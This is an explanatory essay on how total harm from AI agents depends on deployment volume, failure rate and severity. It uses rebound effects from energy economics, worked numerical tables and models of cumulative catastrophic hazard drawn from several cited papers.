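# When growth in AI deployment outruns gains in safety per action

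## How can each AI action become safer while total harm rises?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code, editing records, making payments or writing to customers. Much of the safety work on agents aims to lower the chance that any one action does damage. But total damage also depends on how many actions agents take, and people tend to hand more work to a system they trust. If the number of actions grows fast enough, total harm rises even though each action is safer.

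The arithmetic takes one line. Let N stand for deployment volume, the number of actions AI systems take in a period. Let p stand for the failure rate, the probability that one action causes harm, and h for severity, the average harm one failure does. Total expected harm is then

H = N × p × h

Suppose a company's agents take 1 million actions a day, one action in 10,000 fails harmfully, and a failure costs $500 on average. That makes 100 failures and $50,000 of harm a day. If engineers then halve the failure rate but use of the agents triples, there will be 150 failures a day and, at the same average cost, $75,000 of harm.

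| Case | Actions per day | Failure rate | Failures per day | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 |
| Safer agents, same use | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $25,000 |
| Safer agents, triple use | 3 million | 1 in 20,000 | 150 | $75,000 |
| Old agents, triple use | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 300 | $150,000 |

The last row helps identify what caused the rise in harm. If use would have tripled anyway, the engineers' work cut the day's harm from $150,000 to $75,000, and it would be wrong to blame them for the rise from $50,000 to $75,000. A safety gain adds to total harm only through the extra use it causes.

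### Actions, failures and severity

There is no standard definition of an "action". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and it counts individual tool calls, such as a command, a message or a database query. Anthropic chose that unit partly because it often cannot tell which of a customer's calls belong to the same task. If each call independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure, a task of 50 calls has about a 0.5 percent chance of at least one such failure, and a task of 200 calls about 2 percent. So if developers halve the failure rate per call while typical tasks grow to four times as many calls, each task becomes riskier even though each call is safer. N and p therefore have to refer to the same unit.

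The failure rate p counts actions that end in harm despite any checks. Many errors cause no harm because a filter, a permission setting or a human reviewer stops them. For this reason, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the technical failure, the event that the failure leads to harm once the deployment controls have acted, and the severity of that harm. The failure rate p combines the first two. If an agent errs in one action in 100 and checks catch 99 in 100 of those errors, p is 1 in 10,000. The operator can halve p by halving either the agent's error rate or the share of errors that the checks miss. *R-BED* also allows for harm without a technical failure, which can occur when someone misuses the system or when the system harms people while working as designed. Such harm also counts towards p.

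The same mistake can also vary in severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows its formula from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default times the share lost in a default times the sum at stake. For an agent, the factors are the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money that the action can reach. Severity falls as recoverability rises. Recoverability is the chance that someone detects the damage in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. A payment to the wrong account costs little if a clerk notices within the hour and the bank can reverse it. In the three-factor product, h includes all of this.

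Reliability, R = 1/p, is the average number of actions per harmful failure. In the example, it rises from 10,000 to 20,000. R differs from the success rate because only harmful failures lower it. An agent that gives up on one task in ten but harms nobody has a mediocre success rate and a very high R.

### Gross harm and net harm

H is gross harm, counting only the harm that AI actions do. A full account would subtract the harm people used to cause when they did the same work. Suppose (the figures are invented) that clerks used to do the 2 million extra actions in the example and made one $500 mistake in every 5,000 actions. Those clerks caused $200,000 of harm a day. Harm from AI has risen by $25,000 a day, so overall harm has fallen by $175,000 a day. If nobody did the extra work before, there is no earlier harm to subtract.

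*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of subtraction to estimate the harm from people misusing AI for cyberattacks. It uses the same three factors under other names: the number of attack attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that attackers would have caused without AI from the total with AI. Doing this for ordinary agent work would require knowing how often people fail at each job that agents take over, and how much of the new volume replaces human work. A rise in H therefore means that AI is causing more harm, but not necessarily that the world as a whole has become more dangerous.

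### The product in risk analysis

Multiplying probability by consequence is a very old way to express risk, but one of the best-known papers on the subject, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), warns against it. The paper proposes that a risk analysis should answer what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario yields a triplet of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the full set of triplets. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one downwards produces a "risk curve", which gives the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage.

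On this view, the product is only the mean of the curve. Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the example, one hundred failures a day at $500 each come to $18.25 million a year. A system whose only damage is one $18.25 million accident each year has the same H, but hardly any company or regulator would treat the two alike.

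They also added a category for scenarios nobody has thought of yet. An estimate of p covers only the kinds of failure somebody looked for, so it may well be too low for a new technology.

The same scheme has reached AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite Kaplan and Garrick for their safety score, which equals 1 minus the probability that an agent violates a constraint times the expected severity of a violation. In their test on simulated customer service, the constraints included verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. A language model read the record of each task, marked the violations and graded them, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They kept this score out of their overall reliability average, on the ground that an agent which behaves well 99 percent of the time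 and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would look fine in an average. (They use "reliability" more broadly than R, to take in consistency between runs and robustness to rewording, and on that broader measure they found only small improvement over 24 months of model releases.)

Their safety score is 1 − p × h, which does not include N. The mean is a reasonable measure of whether total harm is rising or falling, as long as failures are frequent and fairly small. If a single failure could be enormous, H can stay flat from year to year while the risk of extreme harm grows.

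### Why testers measure rates while the public bears totals

There are good reasons to leave N out of a safety test. The sample size depends on the tester's budget, and the tester cannot know how many customers will use the system or for what. A rate also lets a buyer compare two systems. For a firm with a fixed amount of work to automate, the system with the lower p × h is the safer purchase. Other industries also use rates. Rabanser and colleagues mention the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which does not limit how many hours airlines fly.

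The harm people suffer depends on the total number of wrong charges, deleted files and leaked records, which grows with the volume of AI actions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed language models that process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but at a billion queries a day it happens about 1,000 times daily.

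Their remedy is to sample many responses to each test query, estimate how likely the query is to produce the bad behaviour, and extrapolate from the worst queries in the test to the worst ones in a larger deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. This helps a developer who knows roughly how large the deployment will be, but the method treats that size as a fixed input and doesn't account for how it might depend on the model's safety.

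Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates total failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, a first approximation that treats queries as independent. He ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The two had scored nearly the same on a conventional test with three samples per prompt, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Repeated sampling separated them, by a margin that depended heavily on what he counted as a failure. Counting only harmful content, Gemma would produce about 5,400 failures per 100,000 queries and GPT-OSS about 1,300. If responses that do not clearly refuse a harmful request also count, the figures become 19,500 and 1,700. Adding gibberish leaves Gemma's figure unchanged and raises GPT-OSS's to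 7,800. The benchmark's designers chose these prompts to provoke trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they show that a published total can't be interpreted without a definition of failure.

Ordinary traffic alone can change the failure rate, p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. The failure rate therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as the system. When use triples, the new requests may not resemble the old ones, so p may differ from the rate measured in testing.

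### Elasticity, and where the question comes from

Kaplan and Garrick explain safeguards with an ocean crossing, which is very risky in a rowboat and not very risky aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. Many people who would never cross in a rowboat will board a liner. Economists measure how strongly use responds to such an improvement in safety with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another.

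If a ferry company cuts its fare by 10 percent and passengers make 5 percent more trips, the response is half the size of the cut. The elasticity is therefore 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign), and the company takes in less money than before. If trips had risen by 20 percent, the elasticity would have been 2, and the company would have taken in more despite the lower fare. Total harm works the same way as the ferry's takings, with the failure rate in place of the fare. The deployment elasticity, ε, is the percentage rise in N that a one percent rise in R causes. For small changes, a rise in R increases total harm if ε is above one and reduces it if ε is below one. ε counts only the growth in N that the rise in R causes, just as the ferry's elasticity excludes trips that passengers would have added at the old fare.

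In 1865, many people in Britain feared that the country would run short of coal and hoped that better engines and furnaces would stretch the supply. William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued in *The Coal Question* that economical inventions would instead keep consumption growing, because they led to an extension of population, works and commerce. He called the expectation that thrifty use of fuel would reduce consumption "wholly a confusion of ideas". The energy blog MasterResource quotes his evidence from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third while total consumption rose tenfold, which means that output must have grown more than thirtyfold. The book covers much else, but Missemer (2012) observes that readers now know it mainly as the first statement of the "rebound effect", or Jevons paradox. The Scottish figures have the same weakness as the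 third row in the table above. They show that consumption rose after furnaces improved, but they don't separate the iron that people bought because it had become cheaper from the iron that a growing industrial economy would have bought anyway.

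## How fast must deployment grow to cancel a safety gain?

The threshold of one for the deployment elasticity, ε, comes straight from the formula for total harm. Since p = 1/R, H = N × h / R, and taking logarithms gives

ln H = ln N − ln R + ln h

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is its proportional change, so the logarithms turn a product into a sum of percentages. If severity stays fixed, a one percent rise in R takes one percent off total harm directly and adds back ε percent through extra use. In the notation of calculus:

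d ln H / d ln R = ε − 1

A one percent gain in reliability lowers total harm by 0.6 percent if ε is 0.4, but raises it by 0.5 percent if ε is 1.5. Energy economists use the same formula with energy efficiency in place of R. The threshold of one for ε assumes that h stays constant, and it would be lower if failures became more damaging as use grew.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) defines a different elasticity that is easy to confuse with ε. The paper also writes expected loss as a product of three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the expected severity. Its "risk elasticity" is the percentage rise in expected loss when the level of automation rises by one percent. The paper holds the system's failure probability and the severity constant, so the whole rise comes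 from a higher probability that a failure leads to harm. Risk elasticity therefore describes how p responds to automation, whereas ε describes how N responds to R. The paper leaves measuring risk elasticity to future work.

### Why the success rate gives the wrong threshold

Companies often report safety as a success rate. Suppose a company counts every action that does no harm as a success, for a success rate of 1 − p. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the success rate is 99 percent. A one percent relative increase raises it to 99.99 percent, which removes 99 of every 100 failures. Use would have to grow a hundredfold to bring total harm back to its earlier level.

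When use responds to the success rate, 1 − p, the elasticity that cancels a small safety gain is far above one. It equals (1 − p)/p, which is 99 when p is 1 percent and 9,999 when p is 1 in 10,000. The formula comes from differentiating the logarithm of p with respect to the logarithm of 1 − p.

The distinction between success rate and reliability matters when estimating the response from data. Suppose that, at a failure rate of 1 percent, use rises by 20 percent for each one percent rise in the success rate. The elasticity with respect to reliability is then 20/99, or about 0.2, so total harm falls by most of the safety gain. An analyst who overlooked the conversion could mistake the elasticity of 20 for overwhelming evidence that safety work increases harm.

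Reliability is also closer to what a user notices. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length of task that a language model can finish without a mistake half the time. If the model gets each step right with probability a, if the steps are independent, and if it never corrects itself, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(a). That comes to 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 138 steps at 99.5 percent and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, just as it doubles R, although the success rate hardly moves. (Their errors include harmless ones, so the R in question is steps per mistake.)

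In their experiments, the simple formula overestimated how well many models would perform. The researchers gave each model a dictionary of words and numbers and asked it to keep a running total as they named one word after another. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the model's record of its earlier answers. The planted mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of models that reason at length before they answer. For the others, an error rate from short tests would understate the error rate on long ones, so p could rise if people reacted to a more reliable model by giving it longer tasks.

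### Large gains

If a safety gain divides the failure rate by k and causes use to rise m-fold, total harm changes by a factor of m/k, so it rises when m is larger than k. This condition is exact for changes of any size. Comparing percentages works for small changes but misleads for large ones, such as when engineers cut a failure rate by half or by nine tenths, as they sometimes do.

The same comparison can be expressed as rebound, which is the share of the expected benefit that is lost when people respond to the improvement. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2014) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but if the owner and the market respond in ways that use up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 percent.

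For AI harm, a k-fold gain in reliability with unchanged use would remove a share (k − 1)/k of the original harm. The extra use adds back (m − 1)/k. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

Rebound = (m − 1)/(k − 1)

| Reliability rises | Use rises | Total harm | Rebound | Average elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | up 50% | 200% | 1.58 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | down 60% | 33% | 0.60 |
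| 10-fold | 10-fold | unchanged | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | up 50% | 156% | 1.18 |

The average elasticity in the last column is ln m / ln k. It indicates the same direction of change as rebound, because elasticity reaches 1 and rebound reaches 100 percent when m equals k. But the two numbers can differ widely. With an elasticity of 0.60, rebound is about 60 percent for a very small gain in reliability, 52 percent for a doubling, 33 percent for a tenfold gain and 15 percent for a hundredfold gain. A rebound figure from a study of modest improvements therefore can't be applied to a tenfold one without adjustment, even if people respond in the same way.

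An average can also hide a period when harm rose. At the company in the opening example, reliability doubled, use tripled and failures rose from 100 to 150 a day. Suppose its engineers then raise reliability another fivefold, but use grows only from 3 million to 4 million actions a day because little suitable work is left. Failures fall to 40 a day. Over the whole period, the elasticity is 0.60 and harm falls by 60 percent. If the safety work had stopped halfway, the company would have been left with more harm than it started with.

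### Rising harm and backfire

The claim that deployment growth "outruns" safety can mean that harm is higher than it was last year, or that it is higher than it would have been without the safety gain. Evidence for one of these may have no bearing on the other.

With severity fixed, whether harm (H) rises depends only on how fast use (N) grows and how fast the failure rate (p) falls. If use grows by 50 percent a year, the failure rate needs to fall by only a third each year to hold harm steady, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If use doubles every year, the failure rate has to halve every year. In general, harm rises if use doubles in less time than the failure rate takes to halve.

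None of this requires knowing why use grew, but we need to know that to tell whether the safety gain backfired by increasing total harm. Suppose that over some period use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, so harm rises fivefold. Suppose also that the safety gain caused use to grow by a factor of 1.5, and that lower prices, better capabilities and the normal spread of a new product account for the remaining factor of 6.7. Without the gain, the failure rate would have stayed the same, so use and harm would both have grown 6.7-fold. The gain therefore made harm 25 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, even though harm still rose fivefold.

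The same record fits other stories:

| Growth in use caused by the gain | Growth in use without it | Harm without the gain | Harm with the gain | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.7-fold | up 6.7-fold | up 5-fold | 25% less harm |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | up 5-fold | up 5-fold | none |
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold | up 3.3-fold | up 5-fold | 50% more harm |

In every row, an observer would see use rise tenfold, the failure rate halve and harm rise fivefold. Dividing log 10 by log 2 would give an apparent elasticity of 3.3, which is wrong in all three cases because it attributes all the growth in use to the safety gain.

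The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a product is going out of fashion, and its use would have halved if nothing else had changed. Engineers halve its failure rate, which triples use compared with what it would have been. Use therefore rises to 1.5 times its old level, and total harm falls by a quarter. Without the engineers' work, harm would have fallen by half, so the work increased harm even though the yearly total fell.

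The energy debate shows how easily the two get mixed up. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a UK Energy Research Centre review of more than 500 studies and reports, correctly describes backfire as energy use above "what it would be without those improvements". *Can energy efficiency deliver on its promises?*, from CIEMAP, a British research centre on industrial energy, instead describes possible backfire in China as energy use "higher than before" the efficient technologies arrived. That description would fit almost any fast-growing economy, including one where efficiency had saved a great deal of energy.

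Nobody can observe the world without the safety gain. This is a large part of why Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, calls the paradox "extremely difficult to test empirically". Researchers have to estimate what would have happened, and some obvious methods are poor. For example, comparing firms that use safer agents with firms that use less safe ones can mislead, because the firms that choose safer agents may have had more work for them in the first place. Gillingham and colleagues report a similar problem in fuel studies, where comparisons of households facing different prices at one moment tend to find a stronger response than other study designs do.

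They also distinguish an efficiency improvement that costs nothing and leaves the product otherwise the same from one that a policy forces on manufacturers, which may also change the price, size or weight. The distinction applies to AI because a developer rarely releases a model that is safer and otherwise identical. The new model is usually more capable and may be cheaper, and customers respond to all of these changes. Growth that came from the better capabilities counts as autonomous when estimating the effect of the safety work, but as induced by the release when deciding whether to release the model at all. People could therefore disagree about whether the same release "backfired" because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

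### Harm added up over many years

If the failure rate falls fast enough to more than offset the growth in use, harm declines each year. If harm declines by a constant percentage, the total over all future years stays within a limit. Suppose a system causes $18.25 million of harm in its first year, its use grows by 20 percent a year, and its failure rate falls by 30 percent a year. Each year's harm is then 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the last, and the total over all years is 18.25/(1 − 0.84), or about $114 million. If the failure rate falls only fast enough to offset the growth in use, harm stays at $18.25 million a year and the total grows for as long as the system runs.

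Total harm can grow without limit even if the harm each year keeps falling. For example, if harm in year t is proportional to 1/t, it falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit. The total stays finite only if p keeps falling faster than N grows and the gap between the two rates doesn't shrink too quickly. Any constant percentage gap is enough.

Deployment cannot grow at a high percentage rate forever. Once N levels off, any steady percentage fall in p, even one percent a year, will keep total harm finite. But p must keep falling, because a mature technology with constant use and a constant failure rate produces the same harm every year, and the total grows without limit.

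A society that loses a fixed amount each year to ordinary failures, such as wrong payments and deleted files, can insure against the loss. It can tolerate this even though the total grows without limit, so the yearly loss is the more important figure. The total over time matters much more when a single failure could be permanent.

### When one failure is irreversible

A catastrophe that ends civilisation can happen only once, so it makes little sense to count how many to expect. The relevant quantity is the chance of avoiding it. Let q be the probability that one AI action causes such a catastrophe. The chance that none of N actions does so is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, which for small q is very close to e^(−Nq). If N and q vary from year to year, the products Nq add up to the cumulative hazard X, and

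Probability of survival = e^(−X)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems take a billion actions a day and that each has a one in a trillion chance, q, of causing the catastrophe. The hazard, X, is then 0.365 a year, and the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe is 69 percent. If developers halve q and use triples as a result, the hazard rises to 0.55 and the chance of getting through the year falls to 58 percent. The elasticity condition is unchanged, so a small safety gain improves the odds in a given year if ε is below one and worsens them if ε is above one. The size of the effect depends on the starting hazard. Doubling X from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the chance of catastrophe from about 1 to 2 percent, while doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the chance only from 95 to 99.8 percent.

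Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use the same multiplication to argue that irreversible risk rises with the number of AI actions even when each action is low-risk. They rightly conclude that organisations should not mistake a low error rate for a low risk to the whole system. But their formal condition, that the average risk per action stays above some positive floor, guarantees only that catastrophe becomes nearly certain if the number of actions grows without limit. Risk could still fall along the way, for example if the average fell tenfold towards the floor while the number of actions only doubled. They hold the risk per action constant in their proof, so it doesn't cover the case in which safety improves.

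If the risk per actor is constant, even slow growth in the number of actors considerably shortens the time a civilisation is likely to last. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) assumes that each actor has the same yearly chance of using a civilisation-ending technology. If a civilisation with a constant number of actors has an even chance of lasting 600 years, growth of 1 percent a year in that number cuts the 600 years to about 190. A fall of about 1 percent a year in the risk per actor would restore the 600 years. The civilisation still could not survive in the long run, because the total yearly risk would stay constant instead of falling.

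Even if the yearly hazard grows slowly or levels off, catastrophe still follows eventually. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world where transformative AI speeds up economic growth and does nothing to reduce extinction risk. In one version, the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds only a fixed amount to it each year. In another, it rises towards a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.1 percent a year, for example, the chance of surviving a thousand years after reaching it is about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving five thousand is below 1 percent. For this version, the paper finds that a planner whose risk aversion exceeds a certain level would accept only a very low ceiling, however much AI raised the growth rate.

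### Can faster growth make survival more likely?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyzes cumulative hazard and concludes that faster technological growth usually improves the odds of long-term survival. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time, and humanity has some chance of a long future only if the hazard rate, added up over all time, is finite.

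Their basic argument assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If a given level carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a civilisation that spends 50 years there faces a risk of about 5 percent, and one that passes through in 25 years faces about half that. Growth that speeds up progress at every level therefore cuts the time spent at each dangerous one. If later levels are safe enough that the hazard summed over all time is finite, acceleration lowers that sum. If they aren't, catastrophe was already certain at the old speed, so acceleration cannot make the odds worse, and a permanent acceleration might make survival possible. Stopping at the present level would mean facing the present hazard forever.

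A counterexample in the same paper fits AI deployment better. In it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard the product of a technology level, which can accelerate, and a risk index, which falls independently in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If the technology level is N and the index is q, this is the product at issue here. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. If N grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.02 and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 98 percent. If N instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the chance of surviving is 83 percent for the first century and 14 percent for ten thousand years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

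In the faster case, q still falls faster than N grows, and after a century the yearly hazard has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. The probability of surviving indefinitely is still zero, because the hazard declines too slowly for its sum to converge. Someone who watched the yearly risk fall over that century could reasonably believe that the problem was resolving on its own. The dividing line is deployment growth in direct proportion to 1 + t, where the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t) and its sum only just fails to converge.

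Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that q might keep falling fast enough because societies pay more for safety as they grow richer. In their model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up to reduce the hazard. At first, people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

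Whether this works depends on two conditions. First, as technology advances, putting all the gains from growth into safety must be able to lower the hazard while consumption stays at its old level. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. The number γ measures how quickly it falls. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. Survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. At 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which, as before, is too slow.

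Their example assumes a γ of 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard keeps rising for about 25 years before it starts to fall, and their formula implies that in the long run it falls by only 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the parameters partly for clarity, so the direction of these results deserves more attention than their size.

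The argument for passing quickly through dangerous levels applies to AI agents only if their risk accumulates with time. If the risk comes from each action instead, a firm that deploys agents faster takes the same risks sooner, or takes more of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover a related case, in which each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of disaster. If that chance does not depend on how many experiments run at once, and there is no policy response, the total risk depends only on the number and danger of the experiments, not on the speed of progress.

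A policy response can make the model favour speed again in this case, though partly because of how the model treats the cost of safety. One sacrifice of consumption protects against all the experiments under way at the time, so running them together takes a smaller total sacrifice than running them one after another. In the paper, monitoring wastewater for new diseases is an example that fits this assumption, and safety equipment in each laboratory is one that doesn't. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. Better training lowers the failure rate of every copy of a model at once, whereas a human reviewer who approves payments has to be paid for each batch. The more safety depends on measures like human review, the harder it is for q to keep up with N.

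The result also requires that the planner sets the right policy and that growth speeds up safety technologies along with dangerous ones. AI deployment could easily speed up while the institutions that check it move at their old pace, as in the counterexample. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. They add that their paper is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

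Versions of this work have differed in their optimism. Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential risk and growth*, already had the curve that rises and then falls, but in the abstract of the original draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and research yields diminishing returns. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", given that some risky technology already exists. They consider slower growth worse on both counts, since speeding up to the risk-minimising rate raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. Above that rate the two goals conflict, and nobody has yet measured the rate for AI deployment.

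## What does energy economics mean by rebound, and how does it apply to AI agents?

When the deployment elasticity, ε, is above one, a safety gain backfires, but the elasticity doesn't explain why anyone would run so many more agents. Energy economists have identified several mechanisms by which more efficient engines and boilers lead to more driving and heating, and most of them have a counterpart for AI agents.

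Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in a working paper for the UK Energy Research Centre, start from the fact that people want energy only for the "useful work" it does, such as the kilometres a car is driven. Energy use equals useful work divided by energy efficiency. The efficiency elasticity of energy demand, the percentage change in energy use when efficiency rises by one percent, therefore equals the efficiency elasticity of useful work minus one. If a one percent gain in fuel efficiency leads people to drive 0.1 percent further, their fuel use falls by 0.9 percent.

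Harmful failures equal actions divided by reliability, so each term has a match:

| Energy | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Useful work, such as kilometres driven | Actions, N |
| Energy used | Harmful failures, N/R |
| Energy efficiency, such as kilometres per litre | Reliability, R |
| Price of energy | What one failure costs the deployer |
| Efficiency elasticity of useful work | Deployment elasticity, ε |

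Writing on AI sometimes confuses rebound with backfire. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), which concerns computing power, lists elastic demand as a condition for direct rebound. Economists call demand elastic when its elasticity is above one, which is the condition for backfire. Much smaller increases in demand also cause rebound, because they use up part of the saving.

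### Four places where use can grow

People can respond to a more efficient appliance by buying more of them, buying bigger ones or running them for longer. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell therefore split the elasticity of useful work into the sum of three elasticities, for the number of devices, their capacity and their utilisation. A more efficient refrigerator won't run for more hours, but households may buy a second one or a larger one. Most studies of cars measure only the kilometres driven, so they miss drivers who switch to a heavier vehicle or stop sharing lifts.

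The same can be done for agents by writing N as a product:

N = organisations × agents per organisation × tasks per agent × actions per task

The percentage changes of the four factors add up for small changes, so ε is the sum of four elasticities. Suppose, with invented figures, that reliability doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 actions per failure:

| | Before | After | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
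| Organisations using agents | 100 | 115 | 0.20 |
| Agents per organisation | 10 | 12.3 | 0.30 |
| Tasks per agent per day | 50 | 59.5 | 0.25 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 26.4 | 0.40 |
| Actions per day, N | 1 million | 2.22 million | 1.15 |
| Harmful failures per day | 100 | 111 | 0.15 |

Together, the four responses raise ε above one and increase failures by 11 percent, though none looks alarming alone. An analyst who counted only tasks and assumed that each still took 20 actions would get an elasticity of 0.75 and conclude that failures had fallen to 84.

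Some of the four elasticities may be negative. If organisations that join late have less work for agents than the early ones, the average number of agents per organisation could fall even as the total number of agents rises. The sum of the elasticities is still correct, but a survey of existing customers would leave out the newcomers, and a count of customers would measure only the change in the number of organisations.

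Different costs also affect different factors. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell point out that once a household has bought an appliance, the purchase price no longer affects how much the household runs it, though a higher price may have led it to buy fewer or smaller appliances. The work of connecting an agent to a company's systems and getting it approved is similar to a purchase price. It mainly limits how many organisations use agents and how many agents they run, while a delay on every action mainly limits how many tasks agents do and how many actions they take per task.

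The number of actions per task is the easiest factor to overlook. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models firms that buy access to AI models. As the price falls, the firms switch from single prompts to agents that reason for longer and work in repeated loops. This multiplies their use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and total spending on AI rises despite the lower unit price. These results come from an economic model and concern price and tokens, not reliability and actions. But a more reliable agent could plausibly have a similar effect, since a lower error rate per step makes longer chains of steps worth attempting.

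### Prices as a stand-in for efficiency

Energy efficiency often varies too little in the available data for researchers to measure directly how people respond to it, whereas fuel prices vary a lot. Halving the price of fuel and doubling a car's efficiency both halve the fuel cost per kilometre. Most estimates of rebound therefore measure how people respond to prices and assume that they would respond to efficiency in the same way.

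Dimitropoulos and Sorrell think that estimating rebound from how people respond to energy prices often exaggerates it. An efficiency gain resembles a fall in price, but demand responds more strongly when prices rise. For example, people insulate their homes when energy prices rise, and the insulation is still there when prices fall again. People who expect to drive a lot may also choose an efficient car, so driving can affect efficiency as well as the reverse. They cite a model of car travel by Small and Van Dender in which a standard regression that ignored this two-way effect overestimated short-run rebound by 88 percent, although other factors may have contributed.

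*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) describes rebound as wider use of AI once efficiency has lowered its price. For AI agents, the price that developers charge per token is a poor proxy for reliability, because a safety gain lowers the expected loss from failures but may not change the running cost.

A better stand-in would be a change in what a failure costs the deployer. Suppose an insurer begins to pay half of every loss for a flat annual fee. The deployer's expected loss per action halves, just as it would if R doubled, and an economist could measure how much use grows. Once insured, the deployer might also relax its checks, which would raise the failure rate p, so the economist would have to measure that too.

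### Direct and indirect rebound

The direct rebound effect is extra use of the service that became more efficient. For a driver, it combines a substitution effect, because driving becomes cheaper relative to taking the train, and an income effect, because the money saved on fuel leaves more to spend on everything, including driving. A firm also has a substitution effect, but it has an output effect instead of an income effect. Lower costs let it cut prices and sell more, so it uses more energy.

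*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, applies direct rebound to AI's use of resources. Applying it to harm extends the idea, and no measurements support that extension yet. If a firm's billing agent stops misreading invoices, the firm might give it invoices that clerks used to process (substitution). If cheaper billing also helps the firm win customers, there will be more invoices to process (output).

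Indirect rebound comes from changes in the use of other goods and services. Gillingham and colleagues give the example of drivers who spend their fuel savings on a flight, which takes a lot of energy, or on books and films, which take little. The size of the effect depends on how much energy is used per dollar of new spending. By analogy, a firm that saves money on refunds might spend it on AI agents for purchasing, which can also make harmful mistakes, or on higher wages, which add no AI harm directly.

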